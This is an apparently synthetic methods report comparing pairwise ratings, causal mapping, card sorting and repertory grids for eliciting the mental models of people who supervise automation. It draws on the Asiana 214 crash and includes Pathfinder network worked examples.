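# Eliciting the mental models of people who supervise automated systems: pairwise ratings, causal mapping, card sorting and repertory grids compared

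## Supervisors, automation and mental models

In supervisory control, a person sets the goals of an automated system, watches it work and steps in when needed, while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, as do operators in power-station control rooms, drivers of partly automated cars and, more recently, programmers who hand tasks to software agents. These supervisors act on beliefs about what the automation is doing and when it will fail. Psychologists and engineers call an organised set of such beliefs a mental model. Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from how supervisors rate, link, sort or compare parts of the system. Four tasks used for this are pairwise relatedness ratings, causal mapping, card sorting and repertory grids, which differ a good deal in what they can reveal and the resources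 they require.

### What a supervisor does

The engineer Thomas Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divided the computers in a supervised system into two kinds. One communicates with the supervisor in terms a human can use, and one or more others control the physical process. The supervisor plans what the system should do, teaches it by giving it commands, and monitors it while it runs. The supervisor must also detect when it has failed or finished, intervene by reprogramming it or taking manual control, and learn from the experience.

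Much of this description still applies, although it predates today's software by decades. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise AI coding agents and asked them to draw their workflows. Planning, teaching and monitoring reappeared, along with waiting, reviewing finished work, fixing code by hand and updating reusable instructions. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers showed the developers Sheridan's stages before the drawing began, although they told them not to feel bound by the stages.

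A supervisor's wrong belief about the automation does little harm in routine operation, because the machine does the right thing whether or not the supervisor understands why. The belief matters when the system changes mode unexpectedly, something fails, or the supervisor must decide whether to take over. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), which draws on earlier human-factors studies, a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but worsens recovery when the automation fails. When people supervise remotely or watch several systems at once, the time available to intervene often predicts a successful takeover better than experience does. A supervisor with only seconds to act has to rely on the mental model they already have. Drivers may be in the worst position. *Opportunities and Challenges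 of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes them as having to supervise opaque driver-assistance systems without strong training or a clearly defined role.

### An automation surprise

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777, Asiana Airlines flight 214, struck a sea wall on its approach to San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, traced the accident to a mismanaged descent, an unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. But the target altitude set in the system was above the aircraft, so the aircraft started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. None of the three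 pilots in the cockpit noticed that this put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen speed, into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it does not control speed.

In older aircraft, the accident investigator Roger Cox explains, a pilot who wanted to adjust thrust briefly had to disengage the autothrottle first. Boeing added the HOLD mode so that the autothrottle would give way when the pilot moved the levers.

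According to the investigators' account, which the Flight Safety Foundation published, the pilot flying thought instead that the automation would resume control of speed after his manual override. He also thought that an automatic "wake-up" feature would keep the aircraft above a minimum safe speed in all circumstances. The feature existed, but it did not work in HOLD. His belief, and the crew's general assumption that the autothrottle was controlling the speed, affected where they looked. The pilot monitoring missed the low airspeed for about 17 seconds and the pilot flying for at least 24. When they tried to climb away, the aircraft was below 100 feet and no longer had the performance to do so.

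Fatigue, unclear communication and inadequate documentation also contributed, so the effect of one false belief cannot be isolated. The accident also suggests that training records can be a poor guide to what supervisors believe. A ground instructor told the investigators that he had warned a group of students, including this pilot, about the exception, so a record of the pilot's training would have suggested that he knew about it.

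Human-factors researchers call it an automation surprise when the automation does something the crew did not expect. Faulty mental models are one suspected cause, an idea that goes back to Sarter and Woods. To see how common such faults are, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain written accounts of these events, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. In the event that was easiest to explain, an aircraft overshot the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, and 83 per cent of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. In the hardest, an aircraft controlled by its flight management computer failed to meet the restrictions on its descent, and only 21 per cent did so. Rank, years of flying, flight hours and the source of a pilot's automation training did not predict who would do well.

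Some of the poor answers may reflect unfamiliar equipment, since the pilots had to explain every event whether or not it applied to the aircraft type they were flying. Even so, the result shows that a researcher cannot infer a pilot's understanding from a logbook and has to measure it some other way.

Similar gaps occur outside aviation. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a .gitignore file, which lists items that version-control software should leave out of a shared project. The agent may be able to read them, so the programmer may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company.

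### What counts as a mental model

Rouse and Morris (1985) observed in *On Looking into the Black Box* that the term "mental model" is used throughout the literature but surprisingly rarely defined explicitly. Control engineers had broadened it to cover knowledge of the system, of the disturbances likely to act on it and of the operator's own strategies. Defined this broadly, a mental model is hard to distinguish from knowledge in general. Rouse and Morris warned that research based on such a definition risked concluding only that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks".

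They dealt with this by asking what all these writers thought mental models were for, and found three uses. A mental model lets a person describe a system (what it is for and what it looks like), explain it (how it works and why it is in its present state) and predict it (what it will do next). The Asiana pilot knew what an autothrottle was for but wrongly predicted what it would do after an override. The rest of this report therefore uses "mental model" to mean a person's organised beliefs about what a system is for, how it works and what it will do next.

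Rouse and Morris conceded that their definition still failed to separate mental models cleanly from knowledge. It also doesn't distinguish between predictions a person retrieves from memory and those worked out on the spot, which matters for measurement. If a mental model is mainly a web of associations, researchers can reasonably ask a pilot how closely "HOLD mode" and "airspeed" go together and treat the answer as a sample of the model. The review *Team mental models* (2000) based its choice of method on this view, treating associative networks in memory as a basis for mental models. But if a mental model is a simulation a person runs mentally to see what will happen, a rating of closeness misses most of it, and researchers have to ask about causes or outcomes to measure it validly.

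Researchers still disagree about what a mental model is, and many seem to choose their methods without considering the question. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems and found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of the research community than on a theory of what a mental model is. Two studies that both report "mental models" may therefore have measured rather different things.

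It is also doubtful that any method captures a whole mental model. Rouse and Morris thought a mental model probably has no single, static form. The same person may think of a car as a device for turning fuel into motion on one occasion and as an extension of their personality on another. Sheridan, in *Automation*, thought it necessary to find practical ways of inferring people's mental models, but called the art "still very primitive".

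Researchers use special tasks to elicit supervisors' mental models because watching supervisors work and simply asking them both have limitations. Performance also depends on other factors, such as what the person noticed and how well he or she handled the controls. An engineer can build a simulated operator that performs like a real one but has been given the wrong beliefs. When asked directly, air traffic controllers in studies that Rouse and Morris reviewed struggled to put their "picture" of the traffic into words, and process plant operators' accounts of what they would do differed from what they did. Rating, sorting and linking require less verbal skill because the answer is a number, a pile or an arrow. However, people are still answering a researcher's questions, usually away from the job, so the gap between what they say and what they do remains.

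### Three distinctions

Arguments about these methods often go wrong because "model" can mean the beliefs in a supervisor's head, the answers on a form or the diagram in a published paper. Elicitation is the task, such as rating or sorting, that a researcher uses to draw out the beliefs. A representation is the network, map, cluster tree or matrix that the researcher then builds. One set of ratings can yield several representations. For example, ratings of relatedness can be turned into a tree of clusters or a Pathfinder network, which keeps a link between two concepts only if no stronger indirect path connects them. In *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie propose Pathfinder networks for studying people who manage highly automated aircraft. A link may be missing from such a network because the supervisor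 never believed in it or because the procedure deleted it.

Researchers also need to separate the content of a mental model from its structure. Content is what a person has beliefs about, such as the autothrottle, the wake-up feature and HOLD mode. Structure is how the person connects those items. The Asiana pilot knew that the wake-up feature existed, so a list of the things he knew about would have included it, but his model lacked the important connection that HOLD disables the feature. Researchers who give participants a ready-made set of concepts can learn something about structure but very little about which concepts participants would have thought of unprompted.

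Finally, accuracy is how well a person's model fits the system, and sharedness is how similar the models of two or more people are, right or wrong. Sheridan treated both as forms of "calibration", the comparison of one set of expectations with another. Let *p* be the probability that a supervisor gives to each possible state of the system, and *q* the probability in the reference, which may be the truth or a colleague's expectations. One of his measures of the mismatch is

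C = Σ *q* log₂(*q* / *p*),

where the sum runs over all the states. It is zero when the two sets agree and grows as they diverge.

A mismatch score depends on whether a pilot's mental model is compared with a colleague's or with how the system actually behaves. Suppose two pilots each give a 90 per cent probability that an autothrottle will resume control of speed after a manual override. Their mismatch with each other is 0, so their models count as perfectly shared. If the autothrottle does not in fact resume, each pilot's mismatch with the truth is log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. A third pilot who gives an 80 per cent probability that it will not resume has a mismatch with the truth of only 0.3 bits, but disagrees with both colleagues. A study that scored only agreement would give this pilot, the most accurate of the three, the worst rating.

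Sheridan defined the amount of "knowledge" in a model as its certainty, meaning how far its expectations concentrate on particular states, regardless of whether they are true. By that measure, the two mistaken pilots' models contain 0.53 bits each and the better-informed pilot's model contains only 0.28.

To score accuracy, a researcher needs a referent model that stands in for the truth. This can be an expert's account, a designer's account or one based on training. Chancey and colleagues suggest that the closer a user's model is to the designer's, the better the user's trust will match what the automation can do. Their proposal is plausible, and they present it as a programme for experiments.

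### Four questions to a supervisor

In pairwise relatedness rating, participants rate how related concepts are, one pair at a time. Researchers usually turn the ratings into a Pathfinder network or a similar representation.

In causal mapping, the supervisor links concepts with arrows that show which concepts raise or lower others. The resulting causal map can be a diagram or a matrix.

In card sorting, the supervisor sorts cards labelled with concepts into piles, putting together those they think belong together. The researcher then looks at which cards end up in the same pile and how often.

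For a repertory grid, the researcher typically shows the supervisor three things, such as three automation modes, and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. The supervisor describes the distinction in his or her own words, perhaps "warns me first / acts without warning", and then rates all the modes on it.

This report compares the methods on four criteria: validity, time, response bias and depth. Validity is whether the representation reflects beliefs that the supervisor holds and uses. Researchers test it by checking whether different methods give matching results (convergent validity) and whether the results predict performance. One good score is not enough, because people can pass a test without the knowledge it is meant to detect, as *Understanding Is a Process* (Blaha, Abrams and colleagues, 2022) points out. Time includes the participant's minutes and the researcher's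 hours of preparation and analysis. Response bias is any influence on the answers that comes from the task or situation rather than the supervisor's beliefs, such as when a supervisor gives the answer the researcher seems to want. Depth is whether a method reveals only associations between concepts or also causes, conditions and the situations in which the automation stops doing what the supervisor expects.

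## Choosing the concepts and the model to compare against

Before supervisors rate pairs or sort cards, the researcher must choose the concepts and, if the study will measure accuracy, a referent model to compare the supervisors' models against. Both choices can change the results. *Assessing Knowledge Structures* describes a computer-training experiment in which the relations between trainees' knowledge structures, their experience and their later performance varied with the set of concepts used.

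### Who supplies the concepts

The concepts can come from experts and manuals or from the supervisors themselves. If everyone works from the same list, the researcher can compare two people's answers item by item, but supervisors can't link a concept that isn't on the list. For example, a researcher whose list of autothrottle concepts omitted the "wake-up" feature would have missed one of the Asiana pilot's false beliefs.

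The bar for counting as an expert can also be low. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* compares three ways of measuring how far pairs of players in a flight-combat game shared a mental model. The eight concepts supplied to the players, such as "find the enemy" and "protect your teammate", came from the game's technical documentation and three experts. These experts were psychology and business students who said they played the game often. That level of expertise is probably enough for studying a computer game, but not a control room.

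Supervisors who name their own concepts may mention something the researcher had not thought of. But researchers then have to merge synonyms and align concepts that name opposite directions of the same thing, as van den Broek, Luomba and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)*. This work is slow, and the result depends on who does it. If one supervisor writes "autopilot gives up" and another writes "autopilot hands back control", a researcher who merges the two loses the distinction between a system that fails and one that does what its designers intended.

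A common compromise is to collect concepts in interviews and then give every participant the same fixed list. For their mapping tool, van den Broek and colleagues drew on 67 interviews with people from 26 institutions around Lake Victoria, which produced 27 factors that might affect the lake's stock of Nile perch. They kept the 15 that came up in at least three interviews, partly because 27 might have overwhelmed participants.

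The compromise has two weaknesses. The interviewees came from government bodies, charities, fish processors, research institutes and community groups, but fishers later drew the maps. In aviation, this would be like interviewing training managers and then testing line pilots. The cut-off also removes rare beliefs. A belief that one person in 50 holds, and always mentions when interviewed, has only about a 15 per cent chance of turning up in three or more of 67 interviews. For a belief held by one in 20, the chance is about 66 per cent. Dropping rare beliefs makes sense if the aim is to describe what most people think. In a safety study, the rare belief may be the dangerous one, so a few such concepts are worth keeping on the list however seldom they came up.

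### The dispute over individual maps

Management researchers have argued about whether participants need a common list. Daniels, Johnson and de Chernatony (1995), in *Collective Frames of Reference, Recognition, and Managers' Mental Models of Competition*, studied how managers in two British industries, offshore pumps and personal financial services, saw their competitors. Each manager named the competitors, arranged them on cards and described how they differed. The resulting maps had little content in common. In the pump industry, more than 70 per cent of managers named each of two leading firms, but fewer than 20 per cent named most of the others.

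Standard similarity statistics require maps with matching items, so Daniels and colleagues asked the managers to compare the maps themselves. Each manager received a booklet of unlabelled maps and rated, on a five-point scale, how close each was to his or her own view. The researchers thought this method acceptable if the maps contained nothing standardised, the raters knew the subject, several raters' scores could be averaged, and the ratings proved reliable and valid. To check validity, they included random maps, and the managers rated their own maps as closer to their views than the random ones.

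A later article from this research, *Task and institutional influences on managers' mental models of competition* (2002), reported on 32 financial-services managers. Hodgkinson (2002) responded sharply in *Comparing managers' mental models of competition*, arguing in the subtitle that "self-report measures of belief similarity won't do". According to the reply from Daniels's side, *On trees and triviality traps* (2002), Hodgkinson saw problems in asking for one overall rating of similarity and wanted to replace purely individual methods with ones that had some standardised component.

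A good reason to distrust an overall rating is that it does not show what two people agree about. One manager may look at which firms appear on a map and another at how they are grouped, and both may answer "similar". The check against random maps is also fairly easy to pass, because managers may simply have recognised their own work. It doesn't establish that the ratings can distinguish a fairly similar map from a slightly similar one. The ratings did carry some information, though. In the pump industry, managers rated unlabelled maps by colleagues as closer to their own views than maps by managers at other firms.

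Daniels and colleagues replied that Hodgkinson's objections did not matter for their research questions, and that his alternative would not have suited those questions. This defence is reasonable, because they wanted to know how a manager's firm and industry influence a map that the manager forms unaided. If they had given managers the list, they would have supplied part of the map they were trying to explain.

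Hodgkinson did not want researchers to invent everything either. *Emotionalizing Strategy Research with the Repertory Grid Technique* (Hodgkinson, Wright and Anderson, 2015) describes a study in which one round of research elicited the issues and participants in a second round rated them on scales the researchers supplied. This is close to the two-step compromise. The wider argument remains unsettled. *Exploring Methods in Managerial and Organizational Cognition* (Hodgkinson, Sund and Galavan, 2018) found no consensus on the best way to elicit causal beliefs.

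For research on supervisors, Hodgkinson's position is stronger because their beliefs about a system can be checked for accuracy. Whether an autothrottle protects airspeed in HOLD has a correct answer, even though there may be no correct map of a market. Similarity ratings can at best measure how far supervisors share a model, and a study of accuracy needs concepts that appear in both the supervisor's model and the model it is compared against. Individual maps are still the better choice when a system is so new that nobody knows what its supervisors believe.

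### How many concepts, and how finely divided

How much time a longer list adds depends on the task. Each new concept adds only one card to a card sort, but in pairwise rating it adds a pair with every concept already on the list, so *n* concepts make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Johnson and Goldsmith (1992), in *Structural Assessment of Knowledge and Skill*, report that most students needed about 45 minutes to rate the 276 pairs that 24 concepts produce, or roughly ten seconds a pair. At that pace, 8 concepts (28 pairs) take under five minutes and 30 concepts (435 pairs) take 71. They put the practical limit for one session at about 30 concepts.

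Short lists can also measure knowledge poorly. In a university course on experimental design, Johnson and Goldsmith found that the ratings' correlation with course performance rose steadily from 0.15 with 5 concepts to 0.74 with 30. Linear interpolation gives about 0.22 for 8 concepts. Eight concepts may cover an autopilot with a handful of functions far better, because it is a much smaller subject than a university course, but a researcher would need a pilot study to check. Participants could also rate only the most informative pairs. A selection of 100 or fewer pairs predicted exam results as well as all 276 did, but a Pathfinder network requires a rating for every pair.

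Johnson and Goldsmith chose their concepts by going through textbook glossaries and indexes, asking the instructor what was missing and then picking a sample, usually of 24. They noted that the concepts experts consider most important may not be those that best separate people at higher levels of expertise. The same problem arises with working supervisors. Every airline pilot knows that an autothrottle adjusts thrust, so a list of such basics would make all pilots look equally good. The list should include the conditions under which the automation stops working as well as the names of its parts.

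The list of concepts also has to divide the system finely enough. If "autothrottle" is a single concept, a pilot cannot express the belief that it controls speed in one mode and not in another. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, cites earlier work in which players' mental models of an AI agent in a collaborative game had three components: its overall behaviour, its knowledge of various topics and its individual outputs. A supervisor can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Mixing levels in one list is sometimes unavoidable, but it makes the answers harder to interpret, as the following list shows.

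The worked examples in later sections use eight concepts from *Pathfinder Networks for Measuring Operator Mental Model Structure* (Politowicz, Sato and colleagues, 2022), a NASA study of a simplified, fictitious autopilot. Participants read either a basic or a fuller version of the training slides.

| Concept | What it refers to | Where the training covered it |
|---|---|---|
| autopilot | the whole system | both versions |
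| heading change | turning the aircraft | both versions |
| route optimization | finding a better route | both versions |
| collision avoidance | keeping clear of other aircraft | both versions |
| speed change | speeding up or slowing down | fuller version only |
| encounter angle | the angle at which another aircraft approaches | fuller version only, as a possible cause of failed collision avoidance |
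| intruder color | the colour of that other aircraft | fuller version only, as a possible cause of failed collision avoidance |
| landing gear | the wheels and their supports | neither version |

"Autopilot" is the whole system, "collision avoidance" is one of its functions and "encounter angle" is a condition that may make that function fail. The same high rating can therefore stand for different relations. For "autopilot" and "speed change", it probably means that the autopilot can change speed. For "encounter angle" and "collision avoidance", it may mean that the angle can make collision avoidance fail.

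"Landing gear" can serve as a decoy, an item with no real place in the system the participants learned about. Someone who rates it as closely related to everything may be guessing or not paying attention, but may also know that lowering the landing gear on a real aircraft adds drag and slows it down. A decoy should therefore be something that participants have no outside reason to connect with the other concepts. Including landing gear also takes up 7 of the 28 pairs to be rated. Pathfinder normally leaves every concept with at least one link, so even a perfect participant's network may join the decoy to something, which makes the raw ratings a better check than the network.

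### What to use as the referent

Design documents can supply a referent, since the designers know how the system works, but they describe what engineers intended, which may differ from what the system does in service. They may also leave out exceptions that matter to a supervisor. Inadequate documentation was one of the contributing causes of the Asiana crash. If the documents contain far more detail than supervision requires, a competent supervisor will score badly for not knowing how the software is put together.

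A referent based on training material is easier to build and fairer to participants, who have at least had a chance to learn its content. Politowicz and colleagues built theirs from the fuller version of their slides and said they did not intend it to reflect an expert's mental model. A score against such a referent measures how much of the training a person absorbed. If the training is wrong or incomplete, a supervisor who knows better loses marks. For example, a participant who linked landing gear to speed change, for the sound reason given above, would lose marks if the referent lacked that link.

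The third option is to give experts the same task as the supervisors and average the experts' answers. Johnson and Goldsmith found that the average of several experts usually predicted students' exam scores better than the course instructor's ratings alone, presumably because averaging removes individual quirks. However, the experts still organised the subject somewhat differently, and an average can describe a view that nobody holds. Suppose that on a seven-point scale two experts rate "encounter angle" and "speed change" at 7, because they expect the autopilot to slow down for some approaches, and two others rate them at 1. The average is 4, the same as if all four had thought the concepts moderately related. Researchers should check how well the experts agree before averaging, and build two referents if the experts split into two groups.

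Seniority is a poor guide for choosing experts, because neither rank nor flight hours predicted which airline pilots could explain automation surprises. Testing how candidates expect the system to behave, and checking their answers against a simulator, would be safer than choosing them by job title.

Researchers who can't find a trustworthy model to compare against sometimes score the internal consistency of a person's ratings instead. Johnson and Goldsmith call this coherence, and it rose with expertise, from novice students to professors. But a supervisor can be consistently wrong, so coherence is a poor substitute for accuracy where a false belief could cause an accident.

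### When the system changes

All of these referents depend on the system staying the same long enough for someone to describe it, which systems based on machine learning may not do. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a doctor who enters the same findings into a diagnostic system before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. Two hospitals can also get different diagnoses from the same findings on the same day if each has updated its copy of the system on local data. A referent built at one hospital may then be wrong for the other. Hatherley also cites evidence that updates disrupt users' mental models and sharply reduce the joint performance of people and machines until the users adjust.

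A system can change without being retrained. *Update Opacity* (2026) also lists new interfaces, changes to the software a system depends on and altered oversight procedures, any of which can leave a user with a mental model of the system as it was before. So a researcher has to record these changes as well as the AI model's version number.

Sheridan's mismatch measure can quantify the problem. Suppose a supervisor gives a 90 per cent probability that the autopilot will miss an aircraft approaching at a steep angle. If it does miss such aircraft, the mismatch is log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. If engineers then fix the fault and the supervisor's belief stays the same, the mismatch rises to log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. A researcher still using the old referent would record an excellent score, and one using only the new referent would record a serious misunderstanding. Scoring the answers against both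 would show that the supervisor's belief is out of date and that they need a briefing on the update rather than retraining from scratch.

This works when updates arrive as separate events. Hatherley also describes continuous updating, in which new data feed into the system all the time, so there may be no "before" and "after" to compare. The researcher's best option is probably to test the system on the same day as the supervisors and use its observed behaviour as the referent.

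Supervisors may not notice that a system has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites findings that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that they tend to assume updates are improvements. It therefore makes sense to first ask supervisors which version they think they are using and when it last changed.

AI agents add another difficulty, because their supervisors can change them. Park and colleagues watched developers write and update reusable instructions for their coding agents. Two developers using the same product may therefore be supervising agents that behave differently, and each needs a separate referent. New users may not have much of a general model to compare with it. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people who had never used AI agents formed their ideas by trial and error, from what the agents happened to do, and those ideas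 remained incomplete and specific to the task. The groups had 9 to 13 people, and experienced supervisors may well differ. Giving beginners a list of general concepts such as "planning" or "memory" risks eliciting opinions they had not formed until the researcher asked.

Some researchers avoid the referent problem by asking about a whole class of systems. The review *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* found that studies either evaluate people's understanding of a particular system or look for lay theories about a type of system. Researchers can compare different people's beliefs about "AI agents" in general, but they have no single agent to check those beliefs against. In September 2026, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues still listed among the open questions how to follow a mental model that keeps changing as a person uses a system.

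## Pairwise relatedness ratings

Aviation researchers have often turned pairwise ratings into networks with Pathfinder, a method that Schvaneveldt, Durso and Dearholt (1989) set out in *Network Structures in Proximity Data*. Supervisors can give the ratings easily, but it is harder to be sure what they meant by "related" and what the network leaves out.

### Collecting the ratings

Two parts of an autopilot may seem related because they do similar jobs, because one affects the other or because their controls sit side by side. Some instructions specify which kind of relatedness to rate, while others don't. Rowe and Cooke, whose work Politowicz and colleagues summarise, asked people to rate the functional relatedness of a system's components. In *Priorities, Organization, and Sources of Information Accessed by Pilots*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Schvaneveldt,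 Beringer and colleagues (2000) said only that they wanted to know how pilots mentally organise flight information. The pilots rated each pair from 1 (not very related at all) to 9 (very closely related).

Jonsson and Ricks (1995), in *Cognitive Models of Pilot Categorization and Prioritization of Flight-Deck Information*, deliberately let 52 airline pilots use whatever definition of similarity they felt comfortable with, and asked them afterwards how they had judged. This suits a study of which distinctions matter to pilots, but it is risky when comparing supervisors, because two people with the same beliefs may give different ratings if one thinks about causes and the other about the layout of the instruments. To find false beliefs about how automation works, it is probably better to ask how much one item affects the other, and to say whether the question is about normal operation or a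 failure.

Participants usually see the whole list before they start, to give them an idea of the range the scale has to cover. A computer presents the pairs in a different random order for each person, so that tiredness and practice don't always affect the same pairs. Jonsson and Ricks also had their pilots rate a small practice set before and after the main task. The two rounds correlated at 0.536 on average, which the researchers took as a sign that the pilots were using the scale consistently. That correlation is moderate at best, since one round accounts for less than a third of the variation in the other.

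The target method shows concepts on a set of concentric rings instead of in single pairs. One concept sits in the centre, and the participant drags all the others into the rings, placing the most closely related ones nearest the middle. This is repeated with each concept in the centre, so eight concepts take eight screens instead of 28 separate questions. The *Pathfinder Quick Guide* says its developers expected the method to be faster than rating pairs, but it was not, although experts tend to prefer it.

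The target method also collects each rating twice, once with each concept of the pair in the centre. Researchers usually average the two, which is sensible if the difference is just carelessness but would discard information if the difference is meaningful. For example, a supervisor might reasonably place "collision avoidance" very close to "encounter angle" when "encounter angle" is in the centre, because the angle matters for little else, but place "encounter angle" further out when "collision avoidance" is in the centre, because it has many other neighbours.

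### From ratings to a Pathfinder network

Pathfinder works with distances, in which a small number means a close relation, so the software reverses the ratings. According to Pathfinder Networks' *Frequently Asked Questions*, it subtracts each rating from the sum of the highest and lowest values on the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, the distance is 8 minus the rating.

Every pair of concepts starts with a direct link. Pathfinder deletes a link if some indirect route between the same two concepts is shorter, and keeps it if the direct link is the shortest route or ties with the shortest. The length *W* of a route made of *k* links with distances *w*₁ to *w*ₖ is

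*W* = (*w*₁ʳ + *w*₂ʳ + … + *w*ₖʳ)^(1/*r*).

The researcher chooses *r*, which can be anything from 1 to infinity. When *r* is 1, the length of a route is the sum of the lengths of its links. As *r* grows, the longest link counts for more, and when *r* is infinite, the length of the route is the length of its longest link, which represents the weakest association along it.

The researcher also chooses *q*, the largest number of links that an indirect route may have. With *n* concepts, *q* can range from 1, which allows no indirect routes and so deletes no links, to *n* − 1, which sets no real limit.

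Suppose a supervisor rates four of the autopilot concepts, and the researcher sets *r* to infinity and *q* to 3.

| Pair | Rating | Distance | Shortest indirect route | Length of that route | Link kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autopilot – collision avoidance | 6 | 2 | through heading change | 3 | yes |
| autopilot – heading change | 6 | 2 | through collision avoidance | 3 | yes |
| collision avoidance – encounter angle | 6 | 2 | through heading change | 5 | yes |
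| collision avoidance – heading change | 5 | 3 | through autopilot | 2 | no |
| encounter angle – heading change | 3 | 5 | through collision avoidance and autopilot | 2 | no |
| autopilot – encounter angle | 2 | 6 | through collision avoidance | 2 | no |

Three links remain, forming a chain from heading change to autopilot to collision avoidance to encounter angle. The link between collision avoidance and heading change is not among them, even though the supervisor rated the pair 5 out of 7.

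Changing *r* can restore the direct link between collision avoidance and heading change. The route through autopilot has two links, each of length 2. Its total length is 4 when *r* is 1, about 2.8 when *r* is 2, and 2 when *r* is infinite. The direct distance is 3, so the direct link stays only in the first case. When *r* is 1, the link between encounter angle and heading change also stays, because its distance of 5 ties with the route through collision avoidance (2 + 3). The network then has five links instead of three.

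Researchers usually set *r* to infinity because adding distances assumes that a distance of 4 is twice a distance of 2, and few ratings justify that. With *r* infinite, only the order of the ratings matters. A supervisor who avoids the ends of the scale gets the same network as one who uses all of it, if both rank the pairs in the same order with the same ties. Researchers usually set *q* to *n* − 1 for one person's ratings and often to 2 for a group's average. Individual ratings contain many ties, which leave extra links in the network. Averages contain few ties, so researchers lower *q* to add links and make the two kinds of network easier to compare.

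### Scoring one network against another

The software's similarity score is the number of links two networks share, divided by the number of distinct links across both. If *X* is the number of shared links and *T* is the sum of the two networks' link counts, similarity is *X* / (*T* − *X*). The score runs from 0 for no shared links to 1 for identical networks.

If the referent for the example has the supervisor's three links plus the one between collision avoidance and heading change, the two networks share 3 links. Their link counts sum to 3 + 4 = 7, so similarity is 3 / (7 − 3) = 0.75.

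A score this high can arise by chance, because four concepts have only six possible links. A network of three links chosen at random would have an average similarity of 0.42 to this referent, and one in five such networks would reach 0.75. The Pathfinder software reports the value expected by chance, and studies with short lists should give it alongside the score.

Small changes in the ratings can also have a large effect on the similarity score. If the supervisor had rated collision avoidance and heading change 6 instead of 5, the direct link would have tied with the route through autopilot and been kept, making the similarity 1. Lowering the rating for autopilot and heading change from 6 to 5 would have had the same effect, because it lengthens the indirect route. A researcher can check how sensitive a score is by changing ratings by one point and recalculating.

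Readers comparing published scores should also check the formula, because some papers call this measure *C*, which according to Pathfinder Networks originally stood for "closeness". Closeness is an older measure that compares each concept's neighbours in the two networks and averages the results.

### Coherence

Coherence measures how consistent a person's ratings are, on the assumption that two closely related concepts should have similar relations to all the others. For each pair, the software takes each concept's ratings with all the remaining concepts and correlates the two sets, which gives an indirect estimate of how related the pair is. It then correlates these estimates with the person's direct ratings of the pairs. A result near 1 means the estimates and the direct ratings agree well.

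The developers treat a coherence below about 0.15 as a warning, although their guide gives 0.20 in another passage. A low value may mean that the person did not take the task seriously or did not understand the concepts, or that someone entered the data in the wrong order. The measure needs a reasonably long list of concepts, because each indirect estimate rests on only two pairs of numbers when there are four concepts, and six when there are eight.

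A well-informed supervisor can also have good reasons for ratings that lower coherence. In the worked example, the supervisor rated autopilot as close to collision avoidance, and collision avoidance as close to encounter angle, but autopilot and encounter angle as hardly related. These ratings make sense if the angle matters to only one of the autopilot's functions. Many conditions in automated systems affect only one function, so when a score is low, a researcher should look at the ratings and talk to the participant rather than exclude them automatically.

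### Multidimensional scaling

The same ratings can produce a spatial map instead of a network. Multidimensional scaling places each concept as a point so that the distances between points match the ratings as closely as possible, and the researcher then tries to interpret the map's dimensions. Jonsson and Ricks used two sets of 20 flight-deck items and found similar dimensions in both: the job an item supports (flying, navigating or communicating), whether it concerns immediate control or long-term planning, and how often pilots look at it. The maps accounted for only 36 and 42 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and experts named the dimensions after looking at the plots. Spatial maps may suit spatial knowledge best. In *Comparing the Ability to Measure and Represent Cognitive Maps*, multidimensional scaling matched people's sketch maps of landmarks more closely than Pathfinder did.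 A network is easier to use for a supervisor's beliefs about which function depends on which condition, because it shows particular links that a researcher can check.

### The NASA autopilot study

Politowicz and colleagues tested whether Pathfinder could detect the effect of a small difference in training. They randomly assigned 48 undergraduates to the basic or the fuller training, each 13 slides long. The first ten slides were the same, and the last three covered speed change, encounter angle and intruder color in the fuller version and background on the economics of new kinds of air transport in the basic one. Reading the slides took about four minutes. The students then rated the eight concepts by the target method and answered ten true-or-false questions.

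| Measure | Basic training | Fuller training | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 5.33 | 6.33 | yes |
| Similarity to others in the same group | 0.30 | 0.35 | yes |
| Links shared with the expected model | 4.42 | 5.21 | yes |
| Similarity to the expected model | 0.32 | 0.37 | no |
| Total links | 10.54 | 11.50 | no |
| Average coherence | 0.25 | 0.37 | no |
| Participants with coherence of at least 0.15 | 58% | 79% | no |
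| Pairs whose two ratings differed | 52% | 53% | no |

The fuller training made the students' networks more alike and gave them more links in common with the expected model, the study's referent, but it did not make them significantly more similar to that model overall. The researchers suggest that these students may have understood the autopilot better without converging on the expected model. The study was also too small to settle the matter, because with 24 students in each group it had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a true difference in overall similarity as large as the one observed.

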